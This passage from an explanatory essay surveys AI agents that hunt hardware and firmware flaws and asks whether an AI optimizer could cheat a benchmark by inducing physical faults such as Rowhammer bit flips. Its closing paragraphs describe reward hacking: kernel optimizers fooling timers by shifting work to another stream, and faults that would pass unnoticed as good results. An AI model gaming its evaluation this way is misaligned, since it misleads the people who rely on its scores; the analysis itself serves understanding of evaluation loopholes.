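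The effect resembles Rowhammer's, but in EDK II the processor correctly executes an instruction that the programmers should not have written. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* quotes Anthropic describing its model's earlier findings as "primarily memory safety vulnerabilities", which are also programming errors.

AI systems have started to examine lower layers as well. The agents in *Mjolnir* (2026) look for flaws in the firmware and design code of security chips. These flaws are mistakes in the code and would be present even if every transistor behaved perfectly.

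Research on side channels gets closer to the hardware. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (May 2026) stated that nobody had systematically studied using language models to discover side channels, and proposed AI-assisted agents for the task. *uGen* (May 2026) uses agents to write demonstrations of microarchitectural attacks. *ProcReverser* (November 2026) uses a team of agents to work out a processor's hidden internal behaviour from the outside, then uses the results to look for vulnerabilities. Automated searches for such leaks are older than these agents, and *ProcReverser* cites several earlier tools, including Osiris.

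An agent of this kind could weaken the objection that an optimizer knows nothing about the hardware beneath its evaluator. It could learn how the processor behaves without the manufacturer's design, by running programs and measuring them. Caches and predictors respond to programs in regular ways, so a few measurements can reveal a pattern. A Rowhammer attack on an unfamiliar memory chip is harder to find, because the agent must discover the layout of the chip's rows and the timing of its defences, with no visible progress until a bit flips. TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that hardware vulnerabilities still require specialist expertise.

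By early December 2026, no published case appeared to show a modern AI system raising its own score by causing a physical fault. This is weak evidence that such systems could not do it. Kernel optimizers already run their own code on graphics processors, as the GPUThor attackers did, but they have not needed faults to cheat, because a few lines that move work to another stream have been enough to fool the timer. Benchmark designers are now closing these loopholes, so hardware faults make up a larger share of the remaining ways to cheat. Designers also rarely check for hardware faults, so a flipped bit that improved a kernel's score would look like an unusually good result unless somebody reran the kernel on a different machine.
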